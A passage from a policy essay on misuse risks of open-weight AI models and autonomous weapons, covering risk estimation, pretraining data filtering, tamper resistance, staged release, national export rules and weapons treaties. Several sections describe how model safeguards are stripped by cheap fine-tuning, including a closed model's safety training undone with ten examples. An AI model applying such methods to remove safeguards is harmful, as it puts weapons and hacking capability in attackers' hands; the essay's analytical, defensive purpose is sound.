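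The problem is even clearer when two companies release equally capable models in the same week. Neither model adds anything if the other is already out, but together they account for the whole increase.

The framework's defenders can reply that if an equally good model is already public, a developer that holds back another one prevents very little harm and gives up whatever benefits the model would have had. This is a fair answer for one company deciding alone, but it is much less convincing for a government, which can make a rule for every developer and so affect all ten releases. A regulator could measure the accumulated risk by comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2023. It could also compare the model with the latest competitor to see how much a single decision could change.

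Neither figure is enough to decide whether to release a model. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the harms and benefits of publishing models that could help with weapons. It says the conclusion depends substantially on which danger worries one most, and it puts the takeover of human society by extremely powerful AI first. Someone with that priority might accept some extra risk of terrorism for the sake of independent safety research, while someone mainly worried about biological weapons might not.

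### What nine empty years show

One way to estimate how often an attack happens is to count past cases. *Slaughterbots* came out in November 2017, and in the nine years since, there has been no confirmed case of a non-state group killing people with drones that chose their own targets. How rare does that show such attacks to be?

Assume that they happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−rT). To find the highest rate that an empty record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

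r = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

Nine years without an attack give an upper limit of 3/9 attacks per year, or one every three years, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, nine years without an attack would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is the highest rate still consistent with the record at that confidence level, not an estimate of the likely rate.

The record rules out the more alarming forecasts. If such attacks had been happening at a constant rate of one a year, the chance of nine years without one would be about one in 8,000. But showing that they happen less than once in 30 years would take 90 years without an attack.

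Each assumption in the calculation makes the record look more reassuring than it is. If investigators recognise only half of such attacks, the limit doubles to two every three years. If armed groups could realistically have obtained the technology only in the last two years, T should be 2, which gives a limit of 1.5 attacks a year.

The assumption of a constant rate is the least believable, because the tools keep improving. If the rate instead doubled every year, the early years would add almost nothing to the expected total, and the limit would apply mainly to the most recent years. Nine years without an attack would be compatible with a rate of 1.5 attacks in the ninth year and 3 in the tenth. Nobody knows whether the rate is doubling, or even rising. But a person who believes that open tools are quickly making attacks easier can't also treat the quiet years before 2020 as good evidence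 about 2027.

Tests of AI models have a similar limitation. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

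### Estimates that don't wait for incidents

When no attacks have been recorded, one way to estimate the risk is to estimate each factor in the formula separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, using the same baseline-and-simulation approach as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For each scenario, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack, then multiplies these to get the expected damage per year. Most of the project's leaders work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk.

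Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate the experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. A hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two tests raised it significantly further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The trials of human hackers also gave conflicting results about who gains most.

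Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and their results show why. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of those quantities than the human experts did. Test scores give some indication of whether an attack will work, but not of how many people want to try it. Better testing of AI models would therefore help least with the most uncertain factors.

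Such a model helps people see where they disagree. Two experts who argue about whether AI hacking is "dangerous" may find that they agree about the chance of success but differ tenfold about the number of attackers. They could then look for evidence on that number. Some appeared in autumn 2026, when the NCSC described faster and cheaper attacks on familiar weaknesses. Its account suggests that AI had mainly increased the number of attempts, at least up to then.

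Other analysts use verbal ratings instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers how wars that don't involve the great powers might affect the attempt rate, success rate and severity of catastrophic terrorist attacks. It rates an increase in expected harm as "likely or probable", particularly for biological attacks. It expresses more confidence in a rise in the success rate than in a rise in attempts or severity. Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but readers can't multiply them to work out whether the combined increase is 10% or tenfold.

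Insurers face a similar problem with terrorism and set prices anyway. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer that sets the price too low can lose money, so it has a better incentive to be accurate than most forecasters do. That incentive would be weaker in an exercise where no one has to pay a claim.

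### Predictions about the first major attack

In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Juelich and others. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

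Casper told Pazzanese that a major event means a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. Fixing the threshold in advance is useful because after an attack people will be tempted to change the definition to fit their earlier views.

Casper also said that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This prediction is hard to refute, because only an attack with a well-safeguarded closed model would count against it, and after such an attack many people would conclude that the safeguards had been poor. The prediction would be easier to test if Casper had given separate probabilities for open and closed models, or had said beforehand which safeguards count as adequate.

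Predictions about how an attack will happen also can't replace an estimate of how likely one is, because ten years without a major attack wouldn't prove any of the nine predictions wrong. After a first attack, though, they could show which analysts had understood the danger and which safeguards deserve attention before a second.

Deciding whether an attack was "AI-enabled" may be the hardest part. Boko Haram's fighters already consult chatbots about routine matters, and investigators may soon find AI conversations on almost every attacker's devices. Those conversations would then be little evidence that AI enabled the attack. Investigators would have to ask whether the attack could have happened without AI, the same comparison that makes marginal risk so hard to measure before a release.

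## Can the spread of open models be controlled?

Nobody can recall or repair a model's weights once they are public, so most efforts to control an open-weight model have to come before its release. Government agencies in Britain and the United States count withholding the weights among the strongest safeguards, according to Zhang, but there is no clear procedure for requiring it. For now, each developer decides for itself and has several options short of keeping the model closed.

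### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it processes trillions of tokens of text. Once a model has learned something, developers find it very hard to remove. They can avoid this problem by filtering out documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining starts. Fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's training to refuse requests, because the model still has the knowledge, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to teach it the subject.

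For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and others trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models had much less knowledge of such threats and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with earlier protections, which developers add after pretraining.

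Casper and colleagues estimate that O'Brien's filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, and a developer that filters badly may find out only at the end of a long and expensive training run. It is also unclear whether larger models learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through and so need stricter filtering. The largest open models are over a hundred times the size of those in the experiment.

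O'Brien and his co-authors also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it that information. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent with a web browser can look up what its model never learned.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, though developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly. Filtering seems to last best when it removes a whole field of science. It works less well on a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness.

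Hacking ability is hard to restrict because the same knowledge helps people break into systems and repair them. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit this ability by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

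By these figures, the filtering looks like a small setback for the model, but it could matter more in a long attack. It removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 only about three months before, so at that rate of progress the filtering set the model back roughly two weeks. But the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needed ten such tasks in a row and their outcomes were independent, the chance of completing it would fall from 37% to 12%.

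Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute support the less hopeful reading. The filtered model still did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. An unfiltered version might have done even better, but the filtering did not keep a very capable hacking model out of public hands.

### Making the weights hard to change

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. In tamper-resistant training, they fine-tune a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, see how well this works, and adjust the original so that the same attack would work less well. They repeat this many times. In a related approach, unlearning, they try to erase the knowledge itself after pretraining.

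Neither approach has been reliable so far. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) estimate that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

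A cost of a few thousand dollars to tamper with an open model would put off a curious teenager, but only one person has to pay it, because that person can share the altered copy. If the work costs $5,000 and 1,000 people download the result, the cost averages $5 per download. A tamper-resistant design therefore has to defeat the most capable person who is willing to try and to share the result. It also has to withstand new methods for years, since the developer can't strengthen the copies people already have.

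Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that some closed models have the same weakness. Many developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service. In 2024 researchers used OpenAI's service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes concludes that a policy aimed only at the distribution of weights does not address the underlying problem. That goes a little too far, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples, refuse the job or withdraw the altered model afterwards. But the weakness is a good reason to apply some of the same rules to fine-tuning services.

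### Testing the worst version of a model

If users can alter a model, testing only the released version is not enough. In August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible in two fields. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, the team trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

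Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology with other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The method tests roughly the capabilities a skilled attacker would have, which makes it much more informative than counting refusals. But it shows only the worst that OpenAI's own team could do with the training methods and harnesses of mid-2025. Both have improved since, and a worse result now would come too late to affect the release.

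The decision also depended on a threshold that OpenAI had set for itself, and such thresholds are getting harder to apply. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected that clear answers to such questions would soon become difficult or impossible. The developer of a closed model can respond to doubt with monitoring, but a developer about to publish weights must either publish despite the doubt or hold them back.

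### Holding the weights back

Delaying the release of weights is a compromise between the two. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or changed the model once the weights were released.

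The two-week delay in releasing the weights was short by most measures. It added about 7 to 12% to a capability lag of four to seven months, and it didn't give outsiders enough time to report before the weights were public. The US government published its assessment of the model on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own at the end of that month. By then, a finding that the model was too dangerous to publish could only have served as a warning. The delay was useful mainly to whatever extent it gave defenders early access.

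A developer could learn more from a longer delay. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a developer offers partial access before a full release and watches for uses it had not expected. If criminals misuse the hosted version, the developer can still change its plans. The delay costs money, because customers who want to run a model themselves may choose a competitor's in the meantime. Staged deployment works only if the developer is prepared to cancel the full release.

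It is uncertain whether developers would do that. Many have published safety policies that commit them to add specific safeguards or withhold a model if its abilities cross a set threshold. Zhang notes that it is unclear whether developers would keep these commitments under pressure. The policies also differ between companies, so one developer can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, which in 2025 published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

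Özcan and colleagues propose a system of tiers, in which a developer would have to show credible evidence that it can reduce a model's risks before publishing the weights. It is hard to decide what counts as credible. If, as Krueger told the Canadian parliament, tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, then the requirement would block either every leading model or none, depending on how strictly it is read. The tiers could still be useful for models whose altered versions, when tested, show little ability beyond that of older open models.

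### After the download

Once the weights are public, the remaining controls apply to the people and companies around the model.

Hosting sites can take down copies of open models. But Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, so staff can't examine each one by hand. Names are little help in finding copies, because users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. Casper and colleagues list tracing a modified model back to its original as an unsolved problem. Even imperfect removal would help, because it would limit the sharing that makes altered copies so easy to get. However, sites would also remove some models that safety researchers use.

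Criminals have no reason to obey a licence, although companies with lawyers and assets usually will. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms may bring the developer revenue, but they don't affect misuse.

Cloud providers are probably the most useful point of control after a model is released. The strongest open models don't fit on a home computer, so most people who want to use one have to rent a server or pay a company that runs it. These providers can check who their customers are and look for signs of an attack.

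Companies that host open models haven't been very good at stopping misuse so far. In the Firefox experiment that Ament and colleagues reported for Epoch AI, the researchers paid outside companies to run GLM-5.3, and none of those companies' safeguards interrupted the work. The attackers who used ARTEX also seem to have relied largely on cheap hosted models. These failures reflect a lack of effort more than a limit on what hosts can do, and a government could require better checks, at least within its own borders. But a provider that inspects everything its customers do would destroy the privacy that leads a hospital to choose an open model in the first place.

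Cheaper hardware also limits how long such checks remain useful. If Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for gaming cards still holds, controls on cloud providers delay private use of a given ability by only six to twelve months.

Another proposal is to make malicious fine-tuning a crime. Britain has a precedent for punishing people over a tool as well as its use. In February 2025 its government announced a new offence of making, possessing or distributing AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. That offence is fairly easy to define because such tools have no innocent use. Models with fewer refusals often do have innocent uses, and OpenAI itself used malicious fine-tuning to test gpt-oss. A broader law would therefore need an exception for research, and prosecutors would have to prove intent.

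They would also have to find the person. Nobody can see what happens on a private computer, so such a law would mostly be enforceable against people who publish or sell altered models. That might still prevent some attacks, since most would-be attackers depend on somebody else's skill.

Civil liability reaches businesses more easily. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that enter the market from 9 December 2026 and can make a company pay for harm from a modified model it supplies. This gives companies a reason to be careful but has little effect on people who act anonymously and have no money.

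### What the European Union and the United States require

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of free, open models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but only below this threshold. Above it, all developers must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, and Özcan and colleagues note that it encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, because they can't easily monitor misuse afterwards.

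Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules and order them to withdraw a model. For an open model, withdrawal would stop the developer from offering it but would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

The Act also does little about people who alter models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be about $33 million. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars, so the change that matters most for safety falls far below the threshold. Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot". Fixing it by lowering the threshold would be hard, because every hospital and student who fine-tunes a model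 would then take on duties meant for its developer.

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued an export control meant to stop foreign governments and companies from getting the weights of closed models. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and it expressly excluded models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The withdrawal therefore did not lift any restriction on open models, though some accounts suggest it did.

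American policy since then has mostly concerned who uses Chinese models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). California requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, but they don't need permission to publish their models.

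The House report of 20 November goes furthest (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). It followed a seven-month investigation of companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which had adopted Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The committees' chairmen compare this with the Chinese network equipment that American carriers bought for years and that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The report's recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

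The report combines two dangers that need different remedies. The first is American companies' dependence on models whose developers answer to the Chinese government. The second is misuse, for which the chairmen cite the thefts from South Korean financial institutions, where public reports say the attacker used a DeepSeek model. Banning federal contractors from using Chinese models would reduce dependence but do nothing about misuse, because the ban wouldn't apply to thieves in other countries. A strong American open model could make misuse easier, unless its developer took more care over dangerous abilities than Z.ai and Moonshot have.

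### China's rules matter most

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a decision by the Chinese government could affect the supply more than anything the EU or the US does. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) described a Chinese government that wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" and, in his next point, to "ensure security and controllability".

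In October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November, but a temporary registration rule took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, companies have to register before they export any of the technologies, which includes licensing them for use abroad.

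Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which said the draft covers large models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, models with more than 2 trillion weights, and models among the ten most capable in the world. The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to publish their models, but neither company had confirmed this.

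Some of the draft is plainly about misuse. It would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws with AI. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesman who warned of harm if non-state actors got hold of such tools. A model that Z.ai trained specifically to find flaws would seem an obvious candidate for restriction.

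The draft would let Beijing stop a release, but Beijing has shown little sign of wanting to do so. The same spokesman said that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry would grant more or less on application. Technology that is already public is exempt, so the draft would not apply to GLM-5.3. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the registration rule took effect.

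The draft also does not cover foreign customers' access to models that stay on the Chinese developer's own servers, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. This exclusion makes sense for a rule about technology leaving the country, but it leaves a large gap in a rule against misuse, because many of the attackers who used ARTEX appear to have reached Chinese models this way.

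### When is waiting worth it?

The main argument for restriction is that publication can't be undone, and a simple calculation shows when this should matter. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth B, that there is a chance p it will turn out to cause serious harm worth H, and that a delay would cost d in lost benefits but reveal whether the model is harmful. The expected value of publishing at once is B − pH. If the developer waits and publishes only a harmless model, it is (1 − p)(B − d). Waiting is better when

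p(H − B) > (1 − p)d

Suppose the benefit of releasing a model (B) is 100, delay would reduce that benefit by 2 (d), and the chance of harm (p) is 1%. Waiting is then better if the harm (H) would be greater than 298, about three times the benefit. So even a small chance of harm can justify a delay. The developer of a closed model has less need to wait, because it can release the model, watch for harm and withdraw it if necessary, which limits the harm.

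The calculation also shows that the argument is weak in two cases. If the delay reveals nothing, the developer loses d for no benefit. If people can already download an equally capable model, most of the harm will happen anyway, and H should include only the marginal risk. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to delay a model only when it is clearly ahead of other open models and testers can learn something about it.

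### Does restriction hide the problem?

Gomes makes the best case against restriction. He expects that if governments limit access to open models without offering an alternative, people will get them through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud services, and turn to providers not bound by Western rules. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall much.

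His evidence comes from related cases. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips in about eight months. DeepSeek produced R1 even though US export controls limited the chips it could buy.

These cases show that people get round restrictions, but not that restrictions are useless, because smuggling raises costs and not everyone is able or willing to do it. The employees in the survey were also using public AI services, most of which keep records, whereas someone who runs an open model at home leaves no record. If that person could no longer get a strong open model and switched to a closed one, their use would become more visible. It would become less visible only if they moved to a pirated copy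 or a careless foreign provider, which would probably happen if the United States or Europe acted alone, because several good Chinese models are free to download. The objection is strong against a restriction by one country, but much weaker against one that the leading AI countries adopted together.

Gomes thinks that if governments paired restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, more people would stay where auditing is possible, though those who want to avoid oversight would still leave.

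His other argument is about the concentration of power, which a joint restriction would make worse. According to research that Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power for AI, and China has about 15%. Most countries can't train a leading model, so their main alternative to an open model is renting one from a foreign company on that company's terms. If the United States and China agreed to stop the release of open weights, they would protect everyone from misuse, but they would also make nearly everyone else dependent on them, which could be hard to reverse.

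Falling prices don't remove this objection because, as Gomes says, cheap access to somebody else's model is not the same as being able to adapt and keep one. A time limit would help more. If the leading countries withheld only the few most capable models, and only until defenders had caught up or better safeguards existed, other countries would be months behind instead of permanently shut out.

### Encryption and uranium

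People who think control is hopeless often compare open models with encryption. In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread abroad anyway, and supporters exported its source code as a printed book, which the rules did not cover. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. By 2000 the government had given up most of the restrictions.

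The comparison with encryption software is accurate about copying, since a file of model weights is as hard to recall as a program, but much less accurate about supply. Any good programmer could write encryption software from published mathematics, so there was no small group of suppliers to regulate. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and only a few companies publish one. Encryption also mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful to an intruder as to a defender.

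Supporters of control prefer to compare AI with nuclear material. Gomes proposes an international institution with a role similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert material to weapons. That system works partly because the material is scarce, hard to produce and countable. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how much missing material would be dangerous. Nobody can count the copies of an open model, and they aren't used up when people run them.

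AI chips resemble uranium more closely than model weights do. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes many thousands of them in large data centres. Gomes proposes chips that verify what kind of work they are doing. He acknowledges problems with older chips that lack this feature, with the scale of the checks and with civil liberties. Even if the system worked perfectly, it would mostly control the training of future models and the running of the largest existing ones. It would not affect open models that already run on gaming cards, and the history of encryption is a better guide to whether those can be controlled.

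## Can treaties and hardware rules limit autonomous weapons?

No one can recall published code, but a swarm of armed drones also needs hardware, which inspectors can find and count. Diplomats are therefore working on a treaty about the weapons. National authorities regulate the drones, parts and explosives that people could turn into weapons.

### What the Geneva conference decided

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 member countries can add a protocol, a separate set of binding rules, for each type of weapon they want to restrict. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the members agreed to keep working on a text about autonomous weapons until 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within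 two years* (2026).

Most governments wanted to start negotiations. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5 to urge CCW members to do so. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine countries that abstained, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports. During the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. The count is generous because it includes states that were only open to negotiating, but it is still a large majority of the CCW's 128 members.

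The United States argued for a non-binding text, which governments could update as the technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Russia contended that international humanitarian law, the existing law of war, already covers these weapons. The proposals differed in what the talks should produce and how fast:

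| | What the talks would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | "Instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

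The final wording took most of a night. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the majority gave up one term after another to keep both countries on board. By about 2 a.m., the draft had replaced the promise of a treaty with a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that advocates binding rules, but news agencies also report that Russian opposition weakened the result.

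The remaining promise, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", commits states to a drafting exercise. A group of government experts has to write a text on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, consider whether that law needs developing, and recommend a legal form for the text. Any member can block the text, the recommendation or the final adoption. A state could keep its promise by attending every session, even if it agreed to nothing.

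The experts will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Their chair will brief the members that November, and the group's report is due in 2028. The experts will have 20 days of meetings over the two years. The seven countries wanted more than that for 2027 alone.

The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement, and earlier mandates partly support that view. In 2021 the members told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Now they want the instrument itself. The task has become more definite each time, but two changes of wording in five years is slow. The outcome also misses the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN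 talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty could get around the veto. A majority of CCW members, at least 65, can convene a negotiating conference open to all states, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August. It counted 66 members that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, but some of them may not be willing to do so without the United States and Russia. A protocol also binds only the countries that join it.

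### What a treaty could do about armed groups

An armed group won't sign a treaty, so a treaty has to work through the governments and companies that might supply the group. Governments can agree not to mass-produce a weapon, which would leave no cheap version to buy. They can agree to destroy or limit their stocks, which would leave less to steal or capture. They can also agree not to sell or give the weapon to others, which would ban gifts from friendly states. Hezbollah and the Houthis built up their drone forces through such gifts.

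A treaty can do little to stop one person from building an autonomous weapon in a workshop. It can oblige governments to make this a crime, but the police still have to find the person. Russell accepts this limit but still wants a treaty, because controls on civilian drones would be pointless if armed groups could buy finished autonomous weapons from a manufacturer. His example of a non-state group buying one, the Turkish Kargu in Libya, is imperfect because the UN panel described government forces using it. But the weapon reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo, so even a binding ban on transfers needs enforcement.

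The text that states are drafting in Geneva concerns how armies use autonomous weapons and would not limit how many their suppliers build. The chair of the expert group told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the text will build on elements the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September. According to 日本時事新聞, these call for responsible human command, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an attack, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. They also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

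The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict, but the experts could not agree on either ban. The first ban would be more relevant to terrorism, because the weapon in *Slaughterbots* is a small drone that recognises people.

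Any limit on production would also need a definition that inspectors can apply. The experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. The version adopted in September excludes attacks in which a person has chosen the specific target and the time. Drones that guide themselves only over the last stretch to the target therefore seem to fall outside the definition, and a country could build any number of them. Such a drone may differ from one that picks its own target only in its software, which the owner could change after the inspectors left.

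Russell proposes building remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit. Inspectors could check wiring much more easily than code, and a software update would not turn a drone into an autonomous weapon. But armies facing heavy jamming want drones that can finish an attack without a pilot, so they have a strong reason to reject this design.

### Chemical weapons as a test

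Scharre doubted that treaties alone would stop rogue regimes and terrorists. Chemical weapons are a fair test, because people have known how to make them for about a century. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of these weapons, and each member must criminalize the same acts on its territory. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and had destroyed all of it by 2023, so no group can steal from those stockpiles now.

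Besides banning chemical weapons, the convention controls their ingredients, which it lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Companies that handle more than a set amount must declare it, and international inspectors visit their plants. Some forty countries also coordinate export licences through the Australia Group, an informal body. The group works without a treaty, so the American preference for non-binding texts would not by itself rule out similar joint controls on sales of autonomous weapons.

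The results partly support Scharre. International investigators concluded that Syria's government used sarin and chlorine after it joined the convention in 2013, and that Islamic State used mustard agent. Aum Shinrikyo's attack came two years before the convention took effect, so it is weak evidence either way. But no non-state group has killed thousands of people in a chemical attack. The difficulty of making and spreading the agents may explain much of that, and the controls also make it harder to get ingredients in large quantities. The record is consistent with the claim that a ban combined with ingredient controls keeps attacks small but doesn't prevent them.

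Most armies had found little use for chemical weapons by the time they gave them up. The same is probably true of blinding lasers, which members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned in 1995, before anyone had used them in war. Small drones, by contrast, account for most strikes in Ukraine, and armies want them to be more autonomous.

The other difference is that the ingredients of nerve agents have limited civilian markets, while small drones and their parts have large ones. In this respect drones are like chlorine, which water companies and factories use so widely that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not put it on its lists, though using it as a weapon is still illegal. A treaty could outlaw autonomous weapons and stop armies from stockpiling them, but the parts would stay on sale.

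The 1997 landmine treaty is perhaps a closer guide to how an agreement might work without the largest military powers. Governments negotiated it outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines still nearly stopped, including among non-members, but armed groups kept making their own. In 2025, five European members near Russia decided to leave, which suggests that such a ban is weakest where governments expect a war.

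### Registration and remote identification

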